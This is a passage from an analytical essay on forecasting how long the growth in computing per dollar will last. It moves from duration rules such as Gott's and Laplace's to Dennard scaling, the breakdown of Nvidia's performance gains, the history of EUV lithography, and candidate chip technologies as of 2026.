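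A forecaster today can add the partial move from CPUs to GPUs to the reference class. Computing per dollar doubled every 1.1 years in the last decades of Nordhaus's data and about every two years in the GPU data. Growth stayed exponential but slowed, so the move counts as another continuation of the trend only if the trend means exponential growth at any rate.

### Predicting from age alone

Another approach uses only the age of the trend, without comparison cases. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised it in 1969 while looking at the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes Gott's recollection that he gave the Wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years after his prediction.

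Gott assumed that his visit fell at no special time in the Wall's life. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a lifetime, the chance of arriving within the first fraction X of it is X. A trend that has lasted T years and will last at least k more is within the first T/(T + k) of its lifetime. So

P(at least k more years) = T / (T + k).

For a forecaster in 1997 asking whether the trend will last another fifteen years, this gives a probability of 32/47, or 0.68, if she counts from Moore's 1965 article, and 97/112, or 0.87, if she counts from 1900, where Moravec's chart begins.

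Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same figures. After n successes in N trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (n + 1)/(N + 2). If the trend has held in all of N years, the chance that it will hold for one more is therefore (N + 1)/(N + 2). Multiplying the successive yearly chances gives (N + 1)/(N + k + 1) as the chance that it will hold for k more years.

Lindy's law is closely related to both. Under this law, a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from extraterrestrial technology, shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law. If the expected remaining life equals the age T, the chance of at least k more years is (T/(T + k))², the square of Gott's figure. Gott's formula has such a long tail that the expected remaining life is infinite.

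| Counting from | Age in 1997 | Gott's rule | Laplace's rule | Lindy's law, remaining life equal to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 97 years | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1945 | 52 years | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 1965 | 32 years | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1985 | 12 years | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Counting from 1900 estimates the chance that computing will keep getting cheaper at all, while counting from 1985, when growth last sped up in Nordhaus's data, estimates the chance that the recent rate will hold. The 0.87 figure comes from the count starting in 1900, so it is not the chance of another fifteen years at the recent rate.

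In a second paper with almost the same title, Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows where Gott's argument goes wrong. The formula is correct for someone who comes across a thing at random and doesn't know its age. Once the age is known, the chance of k more years is

S(T + k) / S(T),

where S(t) is the share of such things that last at least t years. This equals Gott's figure only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means assuming that lifetimes have no typical length. Caves considers the rule a forecaster's best bet in that situation, but not when anything is known about how long such things last.

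To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet at two to one that the dog wouldn't live that long. Gott declined, although his rule gave him an expected profit of $3,000. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its age at the time of the bet.

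For a trend that has lasted 32 years, Gott's rule gives a 95 percent interval of ten months to 1,248 more years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years for 1,248 years, it would grow by a factor of 10¹⁸⁸. Anyone who rejects that as physically impossible is using information about computing's time scales that the rule leaves out.

Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are independent and share the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before the first trial. Successive years of chip-making are hardly independent, because manufacturers plan products and build factories years ahead. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the second assumption because many processes have chances of success very close to zero.

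As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, the rule also gives an unprecedented event a 50 percent chance of happening in the first period, so a trend has an even chance of ending in its first year. Starting from a 10 percent chance instead raises the 1965 figure only from 0.69 to 0.73, because thirty years of data have removed most of that error.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, if thirty years of growth count as 30 successes, the chance of another fifteen years is 0.67. If they count as two successes of fifteen years each, it is 0.75. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule for events spread over time. If each change of technology counts as a trial, the original rule gives a trend that has survived four out of four changes a 0.83 chance of surviving the next, and one that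 has survived two out of two a 0.75 chance. The probability is fairly high even with two cases, mostly because the rule starts from 0.5 with no cases at all.

### Which regularity to project

All these rules assume that the forecaster knows which regularity to extend. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the evidence doesn't settle this. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

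Curves have the same problem. "Computing per dollar doubles every two years" and "computing per dollar doubles every two years until 2012 and then stays flat" fit any data from before 2012 equally well. Goodman proposed favoring "entrenched" terms, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. This rules out grue, and probably the curve with an arbitrary date.

A long record and everyday use don't help a forecaster choose between trends. In 2004 a forecaster could have projected clock speed, components per chip or computing per dollar. All three had long records, and computer shops had spent years selling machines by their clock speed. Under Gott's rule, the 33-year-old clock-speed trend had a 0.69 chance of lasting another fifteen years, as good a chance as Moore's law had in 1997, but it stopped almost at once.

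Bostrom faced this choice when he restated Moore's law in terms of price. Density and speed had risen together until then, so the record didn't show which of them would continue. Buyers care about price, which makes a price forecast useful but doesn't make the price trend more likely to last. A better reason to expect it to last is that price can fall in more ways than density can rise, for example through better designs or cheaper manufacturing. But that argument depends on what causes prices to fall, which the curve doesn't show.

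### Whether a curve needs a cause

John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Only the first is any good, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different substances. Norton concludes that no general rule justifies induction and that each inference depends on facts about its own subject.

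Goodman's problem means that a curve with no stated cause fits many conflicting forecasts. On Norton's view, the curve supports none of them until someone identifies a fact about chips or their makers that would keep the growth going.

That seems too strict. Farmer and Lafond grant that each technology's costs change from year to year for their own reasons, yet they could forecast the costs and estimate their errors without knowing those reasons. Norton could accept their result, because it is a fact about technologies that their cost trends persist. But the forecaster then has to show that computing resembles the technologies in the sample, which brings back the reference class problem.

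A long record can also be evidence of causes that nobody has identified. If half of the 100 trends had a 2 percent chance of ending each year and half had a 10 percent chance, and nobody could tell them apart, a new trend would have a 47 percent chance of lasting fifteen years. After 32 years, about 26 of the durable trends and two of the fragile ones would be left, so a survivor would very likely be durable and would have a 71 percent chance of lasting another fifteen years. When every trend had the same 5 percent chance of ending, a trend's survival didn't change its chance of lasting longer. The value of a long record therefore depends on how much trends differ in durability, and they surely differ a good deal.

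But better information should override this kind of evidence. If you knew only that an animal was twelve years old, you could expect it to live several more years, but not if you also knew it was a dog. In 2004, someone who had seen only the clock-speed curve could reasonably have given the trend a 0.69 chance of lasting another fifteen years, but an Intel engineer who knew how hot the chips were getting should have given it a lower one.

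## Checking what has caused the growth

Extending a trend is safer when the forecaster knows its causes and has checked that they still operate. In computing, the causes have changed. For about thirty years, chip makers could count on smaller transistors to make each generation faster. In Nvidia's AI chips since 2012, better manufacturing accounts for only about one in eight of the doublings in speed.

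### How smaller transistors made faster chips

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, determines whether current can flow through a channel underneath. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out at IBM how to shrink this switch and keep it working. They divided the voltage and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulation under the gate, by the same factor κ. They also multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one.

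| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | With κ = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | halves |
| Voltage | 1/κ | falls 29% |
| Current | 1/κ | falls 29% |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | falls 29% |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | halves |
| Power per unit area | 1 | unchanged |

Power is voltage times current, so a circuit's power shrinks in proportion to its area. A square millimetre of silicon then holds κ² times as many circuits, each switching κ times as fast, and gets no hotter. Its total speed rises by a factor of κ³, or 2.8-fold when the area of a circuit halves. If the square millimetre costs the same to make as before, a buyer gets 2.8 times as much computing for the money.

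Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5, on transistors with insulation 100 or 20 nanometres thick. The two kinds had very similar electrical measurements once rescaled by five. But the researchers found a property that did not scale, and it ended the process about thirty years later.

### Leakage and heat

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. The amount depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, which is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the scaling rules lower this threshold with every shrink. On a hot chip, each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold raises leakage about tenfold, according to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). The steepness of this relationship depends on temperature, so chip makers could lower the threshold without the extra leakage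 only by running their chips much colder.

Leakage hardly mattered while thresholds were high. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain the compromise designers later faced. A lower threshold lets a chip switch quickly at a low voltage, which saves working power but wastes more power through leakage. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of the working power. Once a chip reaches that point, lowering its voltage and threshold further makes it use more power for the same speed. According to the 2006 IBM paper, high-performance chips reached that point in the 90-nanometre generation, at a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 volts.

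If the voltage stops falling, heat builds up. The working power of a circuit is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. Under the original rules, this changes by

1/κ × 1/κ² × κ = 1/κ²,

but at a fixed voltage it changes by

1/κ × 1 × κ = 1.

Each circuit then uses as much power as the larger one it replaces, but κ² times as many fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

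Chip designers had already used up much of the room for extra heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock frequencies had been doubling with each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised them only about 1.4-fold. Most of the rest came from redesigning processors so that fewer transistors had to switch in sequence during each clock cycle. This contributed to a 30-fold rise in power per unit area, even though voltages were falling. The steady growth in clock speed therefore had one cause that could be repeated and another that had to run out, because each cycle needs time for at least some transistors to switch.

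A forecaster who studied these causes would have known about leakage long before 2004. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an internet forum, people in the industry knew of the limits well in advance but were much less certain whether anyone would find a way around them. The industry had found a workaround before. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, contrary to Dennard's rules. Their chips stayed cool enough because the industry had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much power as its predecessor. A forecaster who knows the cause of a trend can tell which limit to watch, but a workaround like CMOS can postpone that limit by more than a decade.

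Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips could not have gained transistors for so many decades without Dennard scaling, because they would eventually have melted. The argument is reasonable up to about 2005. Since then, manufacturers have kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds nearly level and accepting chips that use more power. The extra transistors still help, but each generation adds less speed than earlier ones did.

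### Several cores, then specialised circuits

Chip makers first responded to the heat problem by putting several processor cores on one chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and slower cores can run at a lower voltage. In IBM's measurements, energy per operation was proportional to voltage to the power of 2.5, so lowering the voltage by 20 percent saves about 43 percent of the energy.

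Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that, over the next two generations, this could let a chip hold four times as many processors, each 32 percent faster, without using more power. Total speed would rise 5.3-fold, compared with eightfold under the original rules. Even that gain depended on engineers solving several manufacturing problems and on programs keeping all the processors busy.

Specialised circuits also save energy by reducing the overhead of handling instructions. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching and organising instructions, not doing arithmetic. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives the example of an ARM processor that uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to handle an instruction and 0.032 picojoules to add two 16-bit numbers. Nvidia, where Bill Dally is chief scientist, reduced this waste by making each instruction do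 more arithmetic. The figures below are for an older manufacturing process, with 30 picojoules of overhead per instruction.

| GPU instruction | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead as share of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications, added together | 6 | 83% |
| Multiplying small tables of 16-bit numbers | 110 | 21% |
| Multiplying small tables of 8-bit whole numbers | 160 | 16% |

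The last two instructions run on tensor cores, which are little use to a program that does one small calculation after another.

### Dividing up Nvidia's gains

Dally has also estimated how much each cause contributed to the speed of Nvidia's chips. His 2023 talk covers a thousandfold gain between the K20X, released in 2012, and the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The factors multiply, so the last column shows how many doublings each one contributed.

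| Cause | Gain from K20X to H100 | Gain from K20X to B200 | Share of doublings to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2 | 8% |

Like Huang's law, this comparison mixes number formats, from 32 bits on the oldest chip to 4 bits on the newest, so it overstates the gain for anyone who needs more than 4 bits.

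The split between number formats and chip design also depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain differently, crediting shorter numbers with a factor of four, chip architecture with 100 and manufacturing with 2.5. The factor of four comes from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8. But in Dally's data, a whole-number multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules at 32 bits and 0.2 at 8 bits, a saving of about sixteenfold, while the energy for an addition falls only about threefold. His figure therefore makes sense if multiplication uses most of the energy.

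In both accounts, manufacturing contributed only a 2.5-fold gain, although Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to 16, then 7, then 5. If each of those moves had brought the 2.8-fold gain of Dennard's rules, the total would have been about 23-fold. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, reports Dally's view that each new processor now needs new inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could essentially rely on the physics of smaller chips.

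A long record of doublings is good evidence about the next one if the same procedure produced them all and still works. If the doublings came from separate inventions, the record is better evidence of how often engineers have had good ideas than of what comes next, and most of those inventions can't be used twice.

### How much of the gain can be repeated

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching one bit. Dally attributes a factor of two to the latest halving. If each of those two gave the same gain, and AI models still worked with one-bit numbers, together they would add at most a factor of four.

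The gain from better instructions is even closer to its limit. In the last row of the instruction table, overhead uses 16 percent of the energy. Removing all of it would let the chip do only 1.19 times as much arithmetic with the same energy, so another 12.5-fold gain from this source is impossible. Sparsity could still improve more, because a chip could skip more than half of the values. That would only work if AI developers can set that many values to zero without making their models worse.

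Adding silicon, such as the second die in the B200, does little for price-performance because the buyer has to pay for it. Nvidia already saves money by selling chips that have a few defective basic arithmetic units. Its H100 design has 18,432 of these units, but the products on sale use 16,896 or 14,592. Bostrom suggested in 1997 that tolerance of errors would allow much bigger chips. Tolerating defects makes each usable chip cheaper, but once most chips are usable, it can save little more.

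A forecaster can get a rough trend at constant precision by removing number formats and sparsity from Dally's breakdown. The remaining causes, which are instructions, manufacturing and chip size, together give a 75-fold gain over twelve years. But prices also rose. If they followed Del Sozzo and colleagues' average for data-centre GPUs, they grew about 5.2-fold, so performance per dollar grew 14-fold, doubling every 3.1 years. If they followed the faster trend for each year's best chip, performance per dollar grew only about sixfold, doubling every four and a half years. These figures are approximate, because the causes are hard to separate and the prices come from fitted trends, but they suggest that much of the recent gain per dollar came from number formats and sparsity, which are nearly used up.

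In 2024, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make AI hardware about ten times more efficient. He estimated that efficiency had risen 1,250-fold over the previous twelve years. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which would last six or seven years if computing per dollar keeps doubling every two years, but his forecast is for computing per watt rather than per dollar. Dally knows the designs better than any outsider, but he works for the company that sells them.

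Computing can become much more energy-efficient without becoming much cheaper. One of Nvidia's test chips performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100. It reached that figure using 4-bit numbers, half of them zero, and running at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range. Chips generally run slowest at their lowest voltage, and this one's clock ranges from 152 million to 1.76 billion cycles a second. A buyer who ran chips this way would save electricity but need many more of them to do the same work.

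Reducing data movement looks more promising. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from separate memory takes about 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. Reading the number from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5. A design that reads from separate memory less often could save a lot of energy, and it would also help programs now limited by memory bandwidth.

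### Who pays for specialised chips

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that when some users switch to specialised chips, progress can slow for everyone else. General-purpose processors improved quickly partly because almost every computer user bought them and so helped pay for their development. When the users who gain most from specialised chips switch, fewer remain to pay for the next general-purpose design, so progress slows and more users have a reason to switch.

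Slow progress in CPUs also makes specialised chips a safer investment. Suppose a specialised chip starts out ten times as fast as a CPU. If CPU speed doubles every eighteen months, the CPU catches up in five years. If it doubles every three and a half years, roughly the rate since 2000, catching up takes almost twelve years, so the designer has more than twice as long to recover the cost.

The loss of shared funding hardly matters to AI developers at present, because they buy enough chips to pay for development themselves. Epoch AI estimates that $60 billion was spent on AI chips in a single quarter of 2025. Without adjusting for inflation, that is at least twice what Bostrom thought the whole industry spent on research and development in a year in the late 1990s. Del Sozzo and colleagues name AI demand as the main driver of progress in GPUs.

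Other users do seem to be losing out. Nvidia has been using chip space for tensor cores instead of circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic can buy from AMD, whose best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at that precision, but they would lose Nvidia's more efficient and better-supported software. So these users no longer benefit automatically from the money that AI companies spend.

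This dependence on AI spending also makes some forecasts circular. Someone who predicts rapid AI progress because computing will get cheaper may be relying on chips that manufacturers will develop only if AI keeps attracting money.

### Researchers and factories

Even when growth is steady, each doubling can take more effort than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth in transistors per chip with the amount of research behind it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend held for over four decades because companies kept hiring more researchers, doubling the research effort about every ten years.

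Their result gives some support to Bostrom's remark that progress could slow once funding levelled off. If transistor counts doubled every two years while the required effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Suppose this continues but the number of researchers stops growing. If the first doubling takes two years, the sixth takes almost four. After fifteen years, the number of transistors has grown about 43-fold, compared with 181-fold at the old rate.

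By the same arithmetic, AI tools that doubled every chip researcher's output would make up for about ten years of rising difficulty. The benefit would be smaller if the tools sped up only design, because companies would still have to build factories and test new manufacturing processes.

Bostrom also saw the cost of factories rising. This need not raise the cost of a transistor, as long as each factory produces enough additional transistors. Whether transistors get cheaper depends on the price of a finished piece of silicon relative to the number of transistors that fit on it.

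Dally's breakdown gives a rough test for this. Moving from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process made Nvidia's chips about 2.5 times as fast, not counting gains from better design. If a square millimetre of silicon also became 2.5 times as expensive, the newer process did not reduce the cost of a calculation. If it became more expensive than that, better designs had to make up the difference before buyers gained anything. A forecaster who expects smaller transistors to make computing cheaper should therefore check the prices of the newest processes as well as how many transistors they fit on a chip.

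### Roadmaps

The trend also lasted because companies planned for it. Bostrom observed that chip manufacturers relied on Moore's law when deciding what to develop, since a company that fell behind it would lose customers. Planning by the law also helped suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, materials and design software, and none of them is much use until the others are ready, so a shared timetable reduces the risk of investing in one before the rest exist.

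Dennard's rules made such a timetable possible because they specified what to change and by how much. Bohr (2007), of Intel, writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that the rules "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry". New generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two. Progress therefore sped up partly because the schedule got shorter, and companies can lengthen it again if a generation becomes too difficult or expensive.

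Published plans could be specific. In 1995, Dennard and two colleagues issued guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. By 2006, the industry's official roadmap gave the thickness of a silicon layer to the nanometre. Because of the roadmap, some of the trend's regularity came from companies' belief that it would continue. But Dennard and his colleagues had already discussed in 1995 why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and planning did not remove that limit. Nvidia's recent gains are harder to plan in this way, because suppliers can't prepare for a number format or a type of instruction that nobody has invented yet.

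## Judging new technologies and physical limits

Shorter numbers and better instructions can speed up Nvidia's chips only a little more, so continued growth depends on technologies that aren't yet in wide use. Bostrom's third premise is that engineers are developing many such technologies. His list of them is almost thirty years old, so a forecaster can check which ones reached volume production, when, and whether they made computing cheaper.

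### What became of the 1997 list

Bostrom mentioned X-rays and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light together as ways of printing finer circuits. They had opposite outcomes, so the table separates them.

| Technology | Volume production for computing | Made computing cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-shift masks | By the early 2000s | Yes |
| X-ray lithography | Never | No |
| EUV lithography | 2019 | Probably, compared with making the same chips on older machines |
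| Electron-beam writing | Never for ordinary chips, though mask makers use it | Only indirectly |
| More layers | Wiring layers throughout the period, stacked flash memory from 2013 | Yes |
| 300 mm wafers | Early 2000s | Yes |
| Gallium arsenide | Never for mainstream processors, though phones use it in radio chips | No |
| Quantum transistors | Never | No |
| Parallel machines | On sale before 1997, in most new PCs by the late 2000s | Yes, for work that programs can divide |

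Lithography prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. A phase-shift mask delays some of the light by half a wave, so that neighbouring waves cancel at the edges and the lines come out sharper. Larger wafers saved money because many manufacturing steps treat the whole wafer at once, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the 200 mm wafers common in 1997.

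Extra layers of wiring mattered because chips need wires as well as transistors. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that chips went from four wiring layers in 2000 to as many as 16.

Four of the nine technologies had made computing cheaper by 2012, when Bostrom's fifteen years ended. All four extended methods that manufacturers already used or had nearly finished developing. The candidates that needed a new light source, a new material or a new kind of transistor had contributed almost nothing by then, and of these only EUV contributed later.

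Some of the changes that helped most were not on Bostrom's list. Markov describes one, the FinFET, a transistor whose fin-shaped channel gives the gate better control over the current and so reduces leakage. Another is Nvidia's tensor cores. The list was good evidence that the industry had options, but a poor guide to which ones would matter.

Markov treated quantum computing as a longer-term prospect. Even a working quantum computer might have little effect on the price trend, because it would speed up only certain problems. Markov gave sorting as an example of a task it would do no faster than an ordinary computer.

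### Why EUV took so long

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines on a chip. In the 1990s chip makers were moving to deep ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 248 and then 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the idea of using EUV back to the early 1980s. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented his first results in 1986 to an audience that didn't believe them. That year, reviewers of an American proposal told the US government that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres, but chip makers went below that size in the early 2000s.

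By the mid-1990s, the industry's roadmap included a new kind of lithography by 2005. An industry task force reviewed the candidates in 1997 and ranked extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. A consortium led by Intel nevertheless aimed to have an EUV machine ready for factories in 2004.

The Dutch company ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006 and its first production machine in 2013. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, began shipping products made with EUV in 2019. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's website, quotes the company's Jos Benschop, who had forecast volume production for 2006 and admitted to being "13 years late".

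Much of the delay came from the light source. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off almost perfect mirrors. ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German company Zeiss solved that problem fairly early, and producing enough light proved harder. The machine makes the light by releasing 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hitting each one twice with a laser. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour, and until it reached that level, chip makers could print fine circuits with EUV but not cheaply. A laboratory demonstration in the 1980s had shown that the method could work, but not how long it would take to become affordable.

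EUV also came close to losing its funding. The US Department of Energy stopped paying for its programme in the 1990s, and Intel stepped in to fund the work. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, left in 2005 after spending an estimated $1 billion on advanced lithography. A speaker that year predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". In 2012 ASML needed money again, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion in exchange for shares. Manufacturers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine in 2001, but by 2010 the price was $120 million.

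The rivals ranked above it did worse. Commercial work on X-ray lithography ended around 2000, according to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*. Nikon gave up its electron-beam method in 2005 because the method could not process wafers fast enough. Experts with far more information than Bostrom picked the wrong favourites, which is a reason to prefer a broad list of technologies to a bet on one.

Chips kept shrinking during the delay because engineers kept improving the old method, optical lithography. In its early days, ASML had expected that method to last only another decade, according to Raaijmakers in *Young ASML had electrons on its roadmap*. But chip makers managed to print features as small as 38 nanometres with 193-nanometre light. They could make still smaller features by printing a pattern in several rounds, but this was slow and expensive. ASML, which sells both kinds of machine,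 estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV.

The success of the old method also made EUV less urgent, which probably added to the delay. Someone who expected in 1997 that EUV would arrive by 2005, and that chips would stop shrinking without it, would have been wrong about both.

### The candidates of 2026

A similar list today would include these technologies.

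| Technology | Status in 2026 | What it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | Volume production of some layers at Intel | Fewer printing steps for the finest layers |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Volume production | Less leakage, somewhat higher density |
| Backside power | Volume production at Intel | More room for signal wires |
| Stacked transistors | Research | Up to twice as many transistors per unit area |
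| Chip stacking | Volume production, mainly for memory | Shorter distances for data |
| Optical links | Common between machines, less so between chips | Less energy to send data over a distance |
| Analogue in-memory computing | Prototypes and small-scale products | Less movement of data |
| Superconducting and reversible logic | Research | Less energy per operation |

High-NA EUV has the best-documented schedule. NA, or numerical aperture, measures the range of angles at which light reaches the wafer. The width of the smallest printable feature is proportional to wavelength divided by NA, so raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 should fit (0.55 / 0.33)² = 2.8 times as many features into the same area. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a gain in transistor density of about 2.9 times for a single exposure.

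In January 2022, ASML and Intel aimed to have high-NA EUV in manufacturing in 2025 (ASML, 2022). *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (ASML, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Intel was using it in volume production for some layers of some laptop processors. This delay of about a year is short compared with the original EUV's delays. But the machine ASML promised in 2022 was supposed to process more than 200 wafers an hour, and the version Intel accepted in December 2025 has a quoted speed of 175 (Killian, 2025, *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool*).

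Most buyers of AI chips will have to wait longer. According to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*, Samsung aims to use high-NA EUV for memory chips in 2028, and TSMC aims to use it for advanced processors in 2030. Larger masks should be ready for production by 2033. They would help most with big chips, because manufacturers now have to piece those chips' patterns together from separate exposures.

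It's also unclear how much money high-NA EUV will save. A machine costs $380 million, according to *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026). Spread over five years of nonstop use at 175 wafers an hour, that purchase price comes to about $50 per wafer for each layer printed, and more if the machine is sometimes idle. That is worth paying only where one exposure replaces several on cheaper machines. Current EUV machines can print the layers that Intel now makes with high-NA EUV, so the 2.9-fold figure doesn't mean a buyer will get 2.9 times as many transistors for the same money. Killian reports that Intel's next process, which will rely more on the new machines, will cost more per wafer than the current one.

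Gate-all-around transistors develop the FinFET design further by surrounding the channel with the gate on every side, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Backside power puts the power supply wires on the underside of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on top. Intel introduced both in its 18A process, for which it advertises up to 15 percent more performance per watt and 30 percent more density than its previous process. Even if buyers received the full 30 percent density gain at no extra cost, transistors per dollar would rise by only about 0.4 of a doubling.

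*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the 2022 edition of the industry's international roadmap, which projects that the distance between gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrinks by the same proportion, density will rise by a factor of (48 / 38)² ≈ 1.6 in fifteen years. That is less than one doubling, so a much larger increase in transistors per chip by then would depend on stacking, a less familiar method.

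Stacking one transistor on another could at most double the number in a given area. The cost per transistor would fall by less than half, because the second layer needs its own manufacturing steps. Intel and the Belgian research centre imec are also working on transistors made from materials only a few atoms thick. However, Killian describes progress on individual manufacturing steps, not finished processors.

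Stacking whole chips addresses a different problem, the energy used to move data, which in Dally's figures can far exceed the energy used for arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending one bit to another chip takes between 1 and 10 picojoules. The shorter distances between stacked chips reduce this energy, and optical links, which send data as light, could too.

Sending signals by light instead of electricity won't make them arrive much sooner, though. Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that signals in optical fibres travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum, and signals in electric cables at 50 to 99 percent. The benefit would have to come from carrying more data or using less energy.

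Markov uses a result by the computer scientist David Fisher to estimate how much stacking chips could speed up computation. If a computation takes T steps on one processor, an unlimited flat grid of processors needs a time that grows at least as fast as T^(1/3). In three dimensions, the exponent falls to 1/4. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the minimum time drops from 10,000 steps to 1,000. That tenfold gain requires an unlimited number of layers, and Markov says that stacks of two or three mainly bring other benefits, such as more bandwidth and fewer defective chips. Taller stacks also produce more heat per unit of surface area.

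Analogue in-memory computing would avoid moving much of the data. A memory cell stores a number as its electrical conductance, and the chip applies a second number as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. Markov observes that analogue proposals appear often but don't solve the problems of reliability, scale and errors that build up in long calculations. These problems matter less for AI programs that can use 4-bit numbers than for most software. Converting currents back into digital numbers still takes energy and chip area, so efficient arithmetic inside the memory doesn't guarantee a cheaper computer.

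Roadmaps are more useful than a list of ideas for predicting dates, but they often assume that engineers will solve problems on time. Markov recalls a consensus forecast that processors in the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 billion cycles a second, but the actual processors reached 3 to 4 billion.

### If only one has to succeed

Each candidate may be unlikely to succeed, but perhaps only one has to. Suppose there are eight, each has a 20 percent chance, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

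1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the projects succeed or fail independently. But a slump in AI spending could stop several of them at once, and most of them rely on the same few manufacturers to mass-produce new devices. To see the effect, suppose that a shared obstacle might block all eight projects, that their chances are otherwise independent, and that each still has a 20 percent chance overall.

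| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks all eight | Chance for each if it doesn't | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% |
| 20% | 25% | 72% |
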